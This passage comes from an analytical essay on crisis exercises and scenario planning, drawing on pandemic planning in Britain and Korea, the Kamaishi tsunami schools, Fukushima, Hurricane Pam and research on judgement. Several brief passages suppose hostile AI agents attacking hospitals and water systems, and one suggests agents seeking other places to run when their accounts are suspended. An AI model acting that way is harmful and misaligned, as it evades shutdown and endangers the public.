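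The study nevertheless claims "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. The survey doesn't support this, since it recorded opinions and nobody compared patient outcomes. The survey could also miss most of the exercises' benefit, because it compared staff within the hospital. Those who had missed the exercises worked that night under the same tested plan, with the same improved blood supply, next to colleagues who knew what to do. The interviews are more persuasive because they describe specific changes that staff made before the attack and used during it.

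The live exercise, Socrates, seems to have helped more than the discussion, Elsa. Of the 28 people who attended Socrates, 24 said it made a difference to how they responded. Five of the 13 who attended Elsa said the same, and three of those five had been to both. The numbers are small, and the two exercises were for different people. Ledbury and colleagues cite a survey of four developed countries in which tabletop exercises were far more common than live ones, which cost more.

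### South Korea's imaginary pneumonia

On 17 December 2019, two dozen South Korean infectious disease specialists worked through an invented outbreak. A family returns from China with pneumonia, nobody can identify the cause, and the illness spreads to colleagues and medical staff. Two weeks later the authorities in Wuhan announced an outbreak of pneumonia of unknown cause.

The Japan Times (2020), citing one of the experts, reported that the exercise "led directly" to tools that Korea used against the coronavirus, including an algorithm for finding the pathogen. The algorithm is a fixed procedure for testing a patient's samples against a list of known causes. But *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*, by Kim, Kang and colleagues on the agency's laboratory staff, dates the algorithm to 2018.

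The exercise made a narrower contribution by convincing the team that they needed a test able to detect any coronavirus, including ones from animals. They had one ready in early January. On 19 January they tested the woman who became Korea's first confirmed case of COVID-19, a 35-year-old from Wuhan whom airport quarantine staff had found with a fever. She tested negative for eight common respiratory viruses and positive for a coronavirus, and its genetic sequence matched the one that China had published a week before.

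Lee Sang-won, one of the experts who led the drill, said it had saved much time (Taipei Times, 2020). It probably saved some, but when the team prepared the test, reports from Wuhan already pointed to a new coronavirus, so people who had never held an exercise would have had reason to prepare the same test. On 13 January the World Health Organization's website carried a method for detecting this particular virus. The drill seems more likely to have saved days, perhaps a week or two, than months.

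By 9 March, 118 Korean institutions could together run about 20,000 tests a day. This relied on private laboratories, quality checks and a legal power to approve commercial test kits in an emergency. Korea created that power after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. The MERS outbreak, which caused deaths and public anger, probably did more to prepare Korea than the tabletop exercise did.

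Lee called the match with the scenario "blind luck", which is true of the date but not of the choice of scenario. The team had been working on a novel coronavirus scenario since September 2018. Lee reasoned that influenza and coronaviruses had caused the most trouble over the past twenty years, and that Korea was already doing fairly well on influenza.

### The schools of Kamaishi

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 left more than 1,000 people dead or missing in Kamaishi, a city on Japan's north-east coast. Yet 2,911 elementary and junior high school pupils escaped. The five pupils who died had been absent that day or had already gone home, according to the Consulate-General of Japan in Atlanta's *Disaster Management Education in Kamaishi*.

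Two of the schools stood just outside the hazard map's danger zone. They had 583 pupils between them, according to MSN Sankei News' *Miracles of Kamaishi as a result of following ‘Three principles of evacuation’* (2011). The junior high school's standard procedure after a strong earthquake was to go up to the third floor. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group's *The “Miracle of Kamaishi”* describes how the junior high pupils left the building instead, and a resident photographed them leading younger children uphill by the hand. The Japan Times (2011) reported that the tsunami overwhelmed both schools.

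Toshitaka Katada, a professor at Gunma University, had been helping the city's teachers with disaster education since 2004. He taught three principles, listed in the Government of Japan's *Lessons from Disasters*: don't get fixed on assumptions, do whatever you can in the situation, and be the one who starts the evacuation. The first means that children should distrust the hazard map, and therefore the scenario behind it.

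Katada and Kanai (2016), in *The School Education to Improve the Disaster Response Capacity*, credit this teaching with the children's survival, as do local teachers. Katada is well informed but hardly neutral. Comparisons with the 2006 evacuation and with adults in 2011 also give the claim only limited support, because the circumstances differed. Fewer than one in ten of the city's schoolchildren evacuated in 2006, but that warning followed a distant earthquake, while in 2011 the ground shook violently for minutes. Adults died at a far higher rate in 2011, but the children were fit enough to run and, because the tsunami came on a Friday afternoon, were together and supervised. Most pupils who were at school elsewhere on that coast also survived, except at Okawa Elementary in Ishinomaki, which lost 74 children.

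So the programme can't be credited with saving all 2,911 lives. The case for it is strongest at the two schools near the edge of the map, where hundreds of children could have died if pupils had followed the building's procedure.

Adults in the same district had also held drills. For the convenience of elderly residents, these drills ended at a nearby disaster prevention centre, which was not one of the city's designated tsunami refuges. When the tsunami came, many people went to the centre, as they had practised, and well over a hundred of them died there.

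### Plans that nobody could carry out

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that some plans could never have worked, and calls them "fantasy documents". When an organisation wants to do something dangerous, such as shipping oil through a narrow channel, regulators and neighbours want to know what will happen if it goes wrong. The plan reassures them, and the organisation goes ahead. Many of the planners believe what they write, so Clarke does not accuse them of lying.

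The oil companies in Alaska had a plan for a very large spill, which called for equipment to reach the tanker within five hours. When the Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, it took more than twelve because the barge that carried the equipment was out of service. Better maintenance would have fixed the delay, but Clarke argues that the companies had still promised something no one knew how to do, since nobody had ever recovered most of the oil from a huge spill in open water. Planners make such promises believable by comparing the unknown event to a familiar one. American civil defence planners, for example, reasoned from ordinary evacuations to the evacuation of whole cities before a nuclear war.

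Even a hopeless plan can leave something useful behind, such as stocks, phone numbers and people who have met each other. But making such a plan is an inefficient way to get these benefits, and the false reassurance may let an organisation take risks it would otherwise have had to avoid.

How polished a plan looks doesn't show whether it is a fantasy. The Manchester casualty plan was an unfinished draft, but staff had tried it out. An easy test is to pick an action the plan promises and ask somebody to carry it out without warning. For the cyberattack plan, anyone can ring the server firm at night to see whether it answers. It is harder to check whether suspending the accounts would stop several thousand AI agents that are looking for other places to run. Until somebody tests this, that part of the plan may be as much a fantasy as the oil spill plan.

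### The year 2000 problem

Even good preparation is hard to recognise afterwards, because the usual sign of success is that nothing happens. Suppose an agency's work cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten quiet years in a row is then

- without the work: 0.98^10 ≈ 82%
- with the work: 0.99^10 ≈ 90%

Ten quiet years are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely if the agency halved the risk as if it left the risk unchanged. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* describes the same difficulty in American public health. The United States has spent well over $20 billion on health security since 2002, but large emergencies are too rare for researchers to test statistically which measures work.

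The best-known argument of this kind is about the Year 2000 computer bug. To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so a program might read "00" as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and correcting the dates. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have disagreed ever since about whether the repairs worked or the danger was never that great.

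Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin point to countries and small businesses that did much less and also had few problems. This is the right kind of comparison, and it suggests that some of the money was wasted. But many of the countries that spent less also depended less on old computer systems, and they could use software that companies elsewhere had already paid to correct. The fault also caused real errors in Sheffield, where a hospital computer got the ages of pregnant women wrong and gave more than 150 of them incorrect results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

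Programmers preparing for the year 2000 could copy a system, set its clock to the last minute of 1999 and watch what happened, a kind of test that pandemic planners can't run. If the original program crashed at midnight and the corrected one kept running, they had direct evidence that the repair prevented a failure, though not of how much damage the failure would have done or how quickly somebody would have fixed it. A cyber agency could use the same method by releasing test agents on a copy of a water company's network, with and without its new defences, but it could only test the agents it already had.

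## What happens when the real event differs from the one rehearsed?

The agents that attack may not be the ones the agency tested, and the crisis may not be an attack at all. The agency could prepare for AI agents and then face a faulty software update that shuts down the same hospitals. It could prepare for an attack on two water companies and face one on two hundred. Or it could rehearse exactly the attack that comes, discover that the server firm's emergency number reaches the sales office, and still have no better number when the attack happens. A wider choice of scenarios would help with the software update and might help with the two hundred companies. It would not help with the phone number, a problem the agency had already found, though people often call all three cases failures of imagination.

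### Britain's plan for influenza

The official inquiry into Covid-19, chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded in *Module 1 report* that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" (Hallett, 2024). In 2019 many people had believed that the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic.

The government's risk assessments contained two worst cases for infectious disease, pandemic influenza and a new infection of some other kind. The scale of the second was based on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, none of them in the UK.

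| Scenario or event | Deaths in the UK |
|---|---|
| Pandemic influenza, 2019 worst case | 820,000 |
| Other new infection, 2019 worst case | 200 |
| Influenza in Exercise Cygnus, 2016 | 200,000 to 400,000 |
| Covid-19, up to June 2023 | about 225,000 |

Covid-19 fell between the two worst-case scenarios. It was a coronavirus, like SARS, but it killed more than a thousand times as many people as died in the scenario based on SARS.

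Planning for influenza was reasonable. Experts across the Western world rated it the greatest large-scale health threat, and Hallett agrees that it still is. The mistake was to leave out any other disease that could spread as widely. In 2018 the World Health Organization's list of priority diseases already included SARS, MERS and an unknown "Disease X", yet some witnesses told the Inquiry that nobody could have foreseen Covid-19.

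Britain's only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5% of those people would die. For a population of 67 million, this gives

67,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths

The strategy offered ways to cope with these deaths but hardly any to prevent them, because its drafters thought a new virus would almost certainly spread whatever the government did. They expected healthy people to carry on with their daily lives and follow official advice voluntarily. They also thought the strategy would work for other respiratory diseases, a belief officials expressed as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

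The assumption about the pandemic's size held up fairly well, although lockdowns and vaccines kept deaths down. The assumption that nothing could stop the spread did not hold up, as South Korea and Taiwan contained the virus for a long time with testing, tracing and quarantine. In March 2020, British ministers decided that they could not accept the deaths expected under the strategy, so they dropped it and imposed a lockdown that no one had planned.

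Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when the pandemic began, told the Inquiry that this fatalism was a much bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. He had been responsible for the strategy for about twenty months by that point, so he has an interest in blaming a doctrine he inherited, but he may well be right. The two errors are also connected. Influenza passes from one person to the next in about three days and Covid-19 in five or six, according to World Health Organization figures from March 2020, so contact tracers have much less time to interrupt the spread of influenza. Giving up on containment therefore made more sense for the influenza pandemic the planners expected than for Covid-19.

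*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses the British case to argue that capabilities built for one scenario rarely work in another. It says the response failed because planners had not expected people without symptoms to spread the disease. This explanation is doubtful. Hallett's table of past epidemics lists infection without symptoms as widespread in the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, but not in SARS. People without symptoms are not always infectious, but their role in spreading Covid-19 should have surprised someone planning for SARS more than someone planning for influenza.

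### Cygnus and Alice

Britain held two relevant exercises in 2016. In February, health officials in London worked through Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS. The scenario began with three patients and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed whether to isolate people in hotels, whether the law allowed it, and how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a briefing on the Korean outbreak, and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. No one was assigned to carry them out, and the health department never completed the briefing. The association that represents English councils first heard of Alice in 2022.

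Exercise Cygnus, in October, was far larger. More than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and six prisons spent three days responding to a simulated influenza pandemic. According to Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017), the scenario began in the seventh week of the response, when the government had ordered a vaccine but not yet received it. Participants therefore concentrated on treating the sick and keeping services running, and never practised the first six weeks, when a government might still try to stop the virus.

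Cygnus still exposed serious problems. The command structure was sound, but the country's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Local officials doubted that social care could absorb the patients hospitals planned to send there. Participants also made decisions, including some about mass burials, without evidence of how the public would react.

Alice covered useful measures for a few dozen patients, while Cygnus covered a realistic number of deaths without those measures. According to Hallett, nobody in the health department or its public health agency combined the two exercises and asked how Britain might slow a new disease that was spreading widely.

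In February 2017 a committee of ministers agreed that officials should consider keeping non-essential workers at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to slow transmission. Officials set up a board to do the work that followed the Cygnus pandemic exercise, but its plan left out all three. The committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year while staff worked on Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete. Yellowhammer explains only part of the delay, since the board had meant to finish in 2018 and was already late.

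### What Pegasus changed

The next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, took place over three days in September and October 2025. The ministerial statement *Pandemic Preparedness* (UK Parliament, 2025) describes it as the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history, with every government department taking part. Pegasus took participants through the main phases of a pandemic from the disease's emergence onwards, whereas Cygnus had skipped the start.

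The invented disease was also different. According to *Exercise Pegasus*, an unofficial website, it was a new form of enterovirus D68 that caused paralysis and hit children hardest. If so, the organisers avoided rehearsing Covid-19 again. Covid-19 mostly killed old people, so a plan based on it might not cover children's intensive care well enough.

In March 2026 the UK government replaced its 2011 strategy with the *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which draws on early findings from the exercise. The government promises tested plans for five routes of transmission: through the air, through food or water, through blood or sex, by touch, and by carriers such as mosquitoes. It also says in *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* that it will build services for large-scale testing and contact tracing. The Inquiry had already recommended these changes, so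 the exercise itself may have changed little. According to Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Pegasus 2025 Debate* (2026), ministers planned a further phase, on recovery, for summer 2026 and promised a full report that winter. Hallett had recommended publishing within three months of an exercise.

Planning by route of transmission covers more diseases than planning for named diseases, but the plans still need testing. Hallett recommended a national exercise at least every three years. At that minimum pace, with one route per exercise, Britain would finish testing all five routes in 2037. The route also doesn't determine how fast a disease spreads or how many people it kills, and misjudging those did much of the damage in 2020.

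### The wave at Fukushima

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, had prepared for a tsunami, but not for one as high as the one that hit the plant.

| Height above sea level at the plant | Metres |
|---|---|
| Tsunami in the original design, 1960s | 3.1 |
| Tsunami in the revised estimate, 2002 | 5.7 |
| Tsunami in TEPCO's internal estimate, 2008 | up to 15.7 |
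| Ground beneath reactors 1 to 4 | 10 |
| Flooding on 11 March 2011 | up to about 15 |

The original figure came from the wave recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. In 2002 a Japanese government panel of seismologists warned that a major tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off the country's east coast, including the stretch off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. TEPCO's engineers tried out this assumption in 2008. They modelled the source of a tsunami that had devastated the coast further north in 1896 as if it were off Fukushima, and got 15.7 metres.

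Senior managers doubted the assumption and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study it. TEPCO gave the figure to the nuclear regulator on 7 March 2011. Four days later the tsunami flooded backup generators and electrical equipment, much of it in basements, and three reactors melted down. The plant's emergency procedures allowed a reactor that lost power to draw it from a neighboring reactor, but reactors 1 to 4 lost power together.

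Misjudging the size of an event does the most harm where there is a threshold. A nine-metre flood would have wrecked the cooling pumps on the shore but stayed below the reactor buildings, while an eleven-metre flood would have started to enter them. A hospital that prepares for half the patients who come can still treat many of them, but a sea wall built to half the necessary height may be almost useless.

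The experience of two other nuclear plants on the same coast suggests that the height assumption was important. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre and met a wave of about 13 metres, but its builders had put it almost 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. At Tokai, further south, the operator had recently raised the wall around its cooling pumps because the local government had published a higher tsunami estimate. The wave would have topped the old wall but did not reach the height of the new one. The work was not quite finished and the plant lost one of its three backup generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool.

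A wall based on the 2008 estimate might not have saved Fukushima. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for the accident. The majority reasoned that such a wall would probably have failed, because the real earthquake was much larger than the estimated one and the water came from a different direction. A dissenting judge argued that TEPCO could also have made the buildings watertight. The dissent has a point, because a watertight door works whichever side the water comes from. The 2008 estimate got the height of the water roughly right but the size of the earthquake and the direction of the water wrong, and a wall designed closely around it would have repeated those errors.

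TEPCO also had almost three years to act on the estimate, so the wrong height only partly explains the disaster. How much blame the company deserves depends on how seriously its managers should have taken one calculation with a disputed premise. In 2012 a parliamentary commission called the disaster man-made, but in 2019 a Tokyo court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence, partly because it did not consider the seismologists' warning reliable enough.

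### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004 about 300 federal, state and local officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for an invented hurricane called Pam. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, paid for the exercise. Pam was a slow storm with winds of 120 miles an hour. It pushed water over the levees around New Orleans and flooded much of the city to a depth of ten feet or more. The officials spent eight days planning search and rescue, shelter, medical care and the removal of floodwater and debris.

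Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans thirteen months after the Hurricane Pam exercise. The officials had worked on the right problem, a flooded city with tens of thousands of people stuck in it, but some details differed. Katrina's water came largely through broken floodwalls, and the storm killed roughly 1,400 to 1,800 people, depending on the count, compared with more than 60,000 in the Pam scenario.

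The plan that came out of Pam was still a draft when Katrina arrived, and FEMA had put off follow-up workshops for lack of money. The planners knew that about 100,000 people in New Orleans had no car. In 2005 Louisiana made its transportation department responsible for arranging to evacuate them, but the department's head later told Senate investigators that it had done nothing about this. After the storm, FEMA promised the state 500 buses on Monday but did not order them until early Wednesday. Thousands of people waited in the Superdome, a sports stadium, without working toilets.

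The lack of transport probably caused deaths as well as discomfort. *Hurricane Katrina Deaths, Louisiana, 2005* (Brunkard, Namulanda and Ratard, 2008) examined 971 deaths and found that about half the victims were 75 or older. Many people of that age can't leave without a lift.

Responders used some of Pam's work. Medical staff set up treatment and staging areas that the exercise had helped to design, and rescuers followed parts of its search plan. The evacuation by car also went well, and more than a million people left the region. This was mainly because state officials had redesigned the road plan after Hurricane Ivan, which threatened the city two months after Pam and caused huge traffic jams. In South Korea, too, a real outbreak seems to have changed more than an exercise did.

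Completing the Pam plan would have brought buses sooner, but it would not have strengthened the floodwalls. The Army Corps of Engineers had designed those, and the exercise did not test for their weakness.

### What carried over from influenza planning

Only some of Britain's work on influenza was worthless against a coronavirus, which suggests that the choice of scenario was not decisive. The worthless part included the government's stockpile of antiviral drugs, which act on influenza but not on coronaviruses.

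Other preparations carried over well. After Cygnus, officials drafted an emergency law for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. They had also done some of the work on handling large numbers of bodies. The stockpile of protective equipment was useful, although it was hard to distribute and some places ran short. The health department's top official, whose own department's performance was in question, told the Inquiry that the country as a whole never ran out.

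These preparations worked because both diseases fill hospitals, keep staff at home and kill people faster than undertakers can cope. A drug that attacks one family of viruses doesn't help in the same way against a virus from another. Similarly, the airline pilots who trained with varied failures benefited from their training when a new problem shared a principle with the old ones.

Even the plan for a no-deal Brexit helped in the pandemic. Two former ministers told the Inquiry that Yellowhammer had left the government better able to respond, with about 15,000 extra staff to redeploy. Departments also understood their supply chains better and held more medicines. Ministers who had taken staff off pandemic planning had an obvious reason to claim these benefits, but the claims are plausible because a medicine shortage has much the same effect whether a virus or customs delays cause it.

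### Did countries with other plans do better?

South Korea and Taiwan had prepared for coronaviruses after outbreaks of MERS and SARS, and both found and isolated early cases quickly. South Korea had spare isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories. Britain's public health agency had never planned to carry out mass testing. Hallett treats this contrast as strong evidence, which is justified in the case of testing.

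But Korea and Taiwan differed from Britain in more than their scenarios. The earlier outbreaks had given them new laws, experienced officials and a public that knew what quarantine was for. The outbreaks may have been what helped, and the plans only one of several results. A country that copied Korea's scenario without having had its outbreak might have found it much harder to pay for empty beds.

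New Zealand is a better test of whether planning for influenza was the problem, because it had an influenza plan too. Its 2017 plan had phases called "Keep It Out" and "Stamp It Out", which covered border controls and the containment of early clusters. The plan expected containment to fail eventually, but in March 2020 the government chose to eliminate the virus. Over the next few years, about as many people died in New Zealand as would have been expected without a pandemic.

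New Zealand's experience supports Hancock's claim that the assumption about containment mattered more than the choice of virus. But it is only one country, and a remote group of islands with five million people can close its borders more easily than Britain can. New Zealand also confirmed its first case at the end of February, which gave ministers time to watch what was happening in Italy.

### How well did preparedness scores predict the outcome?

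In October 2019 a group of American and British organisations published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first, the UK second, South Korea ninth and New Zealand thirty-fifth. Taiwan had no score of its own. The United States and the UK went on to suffer heavily from Covid-19, and many commentators concluded that the scores were useless.

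*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022) compared 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, adjusting for factors such as the age of the population. Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They estimated how many more people had died than usual, which partly corrects for the many Covid-19 deaths that poorer countries miss, and adjusted for rich countries' older populations. Countries with higher scores on the index then tended to have fewer excess deaths. Several of the researchers had worked on the index, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make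 the method wrong. Correcting for age and missing deaths is clearly necessary, because ranking countries by reported deaths makes well-prepared ones look worse than they were.

The two studies measured different outcomes, so both could be right. A higher score probably went with somewhat lower mortality across the world, where some countries have almost no laboratories and others have hundreds. The score was much less useful for predicting which rich countries would do well. Hallett makes a related point about Britain's reputation for preparedness. The country was prepared specifically to carry out the 2011 strategy.

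### The scenario, and everything else

Nobody can say what share of Britain's trouble came from the choice of scenario, but some of the things missing in 2020 have fairly clear causes.

Mass testing and tracing were missing because of the scenarios. Officials could have implemented all 22 lessons from Cygnus and still lacked both, because an exercise that began in week seven gave nobody a reason to ask for them. A larger version of Alice probably would have given officials that reason.

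The lack of spare capacity in social care, by contrast, would have been a problem in any severe pandemic, and Cygnus had already identified it. The failure was in funding and follow-through. Hospitals were full every winter, and a better scenario would not have added beds. A coronavirus exercise would not necessarily have led to action either, because Britain held one and nobody took on its 12 actions.

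The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), cites modelling which suggests that locking down one week earlier in 2020 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. The figure is very uncertain because it depends on how people would have behaved in that week without a legal order. But ministers could have chosen the earlier date with the plans and hospitals they had. The choice might have been easier if somebody had worked out beforehand what a lockdown was for and when to start one, so the delay can't be put down to leadership alone.

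The second report also recommends planning for more scenarios and says this helps decision-makers react quickly, according to the summary in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, had told the Inquiry that the secretariat did little of this because planning for several pandemic scenarios would have taken too much work and it "did not realistically have the capacity". If that is true, the choice of scenarios was narrow partly because of the budget.

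## Does rehearsing a scenario make it seem likelier, or make it likelier?

An agency that uses only a few scenarios rehearses the same ones repeatedly. Its staff may come to think those events are likelier, although an exercise provides no new evidence about what attackers or viruses will do. Rehearsal can also change how likely an event is, because rivals watch each other's exercises and respond to them. Psychologists have tested the effect on belief many times, but there is little evidence about the effect on events beyond a few Cold War episodes, and historians dispute the most famous one.

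### Imagining an event

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the US presidential election, shortly before the 1976 vote. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory likelier than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in how many wins they predicted.

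Carroll explained the effect by the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed such experiments and proposed a different mechanism. To imagine or explain an event, people temporarily assume that it is true and see how well it fits what they know. They then frame the problem around the event, read ambiguous evidence in its favour and look for more evidence that supports it. The alternatives seem less likely because people have not considered them in the same way.

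If Koehler is right, exercises can hardly avoid making their scenarios seem likelier. To practise responding to an attack by AI agents, participants have to suppose that one has happened.

Imagining an event repeatedly seems to make it feel more plausible, at least if the event stirs some emotion. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students list people, places and objects they knew, then combined these at random. For each combination, the students imagined a pleasant, unpleasant or neutral encounter that might happen within five years. The next day they imagined half the encounters four times and the other half once, and rated how plausible each was on a scale from 1 to 5.

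| Kind of encounter | Imagined once that day | Imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The change for neutral encounters could easily be due to chance. The emotional encounters started out less plausible than the neutral ones and caught up, so repetition apparently reduced the students' initial doubts. The students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report the largest increases in detail, ease and arousal. Designers of crisis exercises try to produce all three with fake news bulletins and ringing phones. But this was a small study of chance meetings with acquaintances, and even after four repetitions the average rating stayed below the middle of the scale.

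### Why a longer story can seem likelier than a short one

Scenarios are detailed, and detail causes an error of its own. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that AI agents shut down a hospital next year (A). If they do, there is a 0.5 probability that a company released them by accident (B). The probability of the whole story is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

A story in which a careless company causes a shutdown can't be more probable than the shutdown alone, because the shutdown happens in every case where the story comes true. Yet people often judge the longer story more likely, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. The company's carelessness gives the shutdown a cause, which makes it easier to believe.

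Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who named the fallacy, tested professional forecasters for it in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

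These two figures can't both be right, but we can't tell from them which is wrong. The second group may have been swayed by a good story, or the first may have failed to think of Poland, in which case the scenario corrected an estimate that was too low. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn defence planners that the more events an AI scenario contains, the likelier it will seem. That is good advice, but an official can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a scenario because its exact details will never occur. The Friday night attack, with its two cities running their water by hand on Sunday, has a probability of practically zero. The budget should instead depend on the probability of any attack that would call for the same response.

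### Tetlock's experts and the future of Canada

By the 1990s, consultants were selling scenario exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. The political psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this claim on some of the experts whose forecasts he spent almost twenty years collecting for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had them work through scenarios about the Japanese economy and about whether Canada would break up.

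Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts' probabilities for Canada's possible futures at first added up to 1, as they should. Tetlock then split the question into more specific paths, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of acrimony, and the experts' probabilities for these paths added up to 1.58 on average. The total was 2.09 among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and change their minds readily. Hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything, were less affected.

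Dividing every figure by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1 again, but it doesn't correct the distortion. The example below uses invented numbers to show why.

| | Before the exercise | After, as stated | After, divided by 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada breaks up | 0.2 | 4 paths at 0.2 each = 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Canada stays together | 0.8 | 2 paths at 0.4 each = 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

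The expert's estimate of the probability of a break-up has risen from 20% to 50%, though the expert has learned only that it could happen in several ways. Tetlock's foxes normally forecast better than his hedgehogs, but after the exercise and the correction, the foxes' accuracy fell to about the hedgehogs' level.

The loss of accuracy is the weaker of the two findings. Canada stayed together, so experts who had raised the odds of a break-up scored worse. But Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point in 1995, so an expert who had moved to 50% may have been reasonable. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, also describes the evidence on accuracy as limited. The totals above 1 are a firmer result because they would have been wrong whatever happened in Canada.

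LeCompte adds that imagining a scenario had a bigger effect on specialists than on other well-informed people, especially when the scenario involved change. A crisis exercise brings specialists together to discuss a change. If the organisers also invite open-minded people, as they should, the participants will be those most prone to this error.

Hedgehogs avoid the error by refusing to take odd possibilities seriously, and they do the same with the past. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2017) reports that experts strongly committed to a theory were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. Econlib (2006) concludes from Tetlock's exercises that it is not hard to make people too open-minded. This is true of foxes, but a ministry full of hedgehogs would instead dismiss odd possibilities too readily.

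### Experiments that favour scenarios

Other researchers have found benefits. In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) found that his business students gave wider ranges for estimates such as profit margins and market share after using scenarios. People's ranges are usually too narrow, so this is often an improvement. Schoemaker argues that a vivid story makes an unlikely outcome more believable than it should be, which offsets the person's overconfidence.

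That experiment had no control group. A 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, which did, had the opposite result. After reading one or more scenarios, psychology students became more confident in their forecasts of things like the murder rate in Chicago. The business students knew their subject better, which may also explain the difference.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students in which scenario planning reduced framing bias. This bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently, for example as losses instead of gains. Students who used scenario planning also rated their decisions higher than those who used traditional planning tools, though self-ratings are weak evidence of decision quality.

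*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) had the participants most like real planners. Three American transport agencies had to decide what to build for the next thirty years, and invited company executives, government planners and other specialists to advise them. Each expert spent a morning on one scenario, then heard how other groups had judged the same investments under different scenarios.

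Experts judged 15 possible investments at a port, and about 70% of their judgements changed over the day. Their average confidence hardly changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. The direction of the changes depended on which scenario an expert had been randomly assigned. When an investment was useful in that scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% across all investments. When it was wasteful in that scenario, 69% became less favourable.

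Before and after the third workshop, 27 experts chose between committing money to specific projects and keeping some flexibility about how to spend it. They picked the least flexible option 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards. This shift is a sensible reaction to an uncertain future, but the questionnaire identified which options were flexible, and without a control group we can't tell whether a day of ordinary discussion would have had the same effect. The statistical tests also treated 351 answers from 27 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

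Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, had people play a business simulation in which they could succeed only by abandoning a strategy that had worked before. They report that analysing multiple scenarios helped players do so. This was a laboratory game, but it measured what people did when conditions changed, whereas most earlier studies had only asked for opinions.

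### Who benefits from several scenarios?

These studies disagree partly because they used different numbers of scenarios. Considering a single scenario makes it seem likelier, as it did for Carroll's students and for the transport experts before lunch. But Tetlock's experts considered many scenarios and still made errors of judgement, so considering more scenarios is not enough to prevent them.

The value of scenarios also depends on what people need them for. A manager who widens the range for next year's oil price and an expert whose probabilities for Canada's possible futures add up to 158% may both have come to see several outcomes as more possible. This helps the manager if the original range was too narrow, but it hurts the expert, because the probabilities of competing futures can't add up to more than 100%. So scenarios should help most when people are too sure of one future, and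 least when they already had sensible odds.

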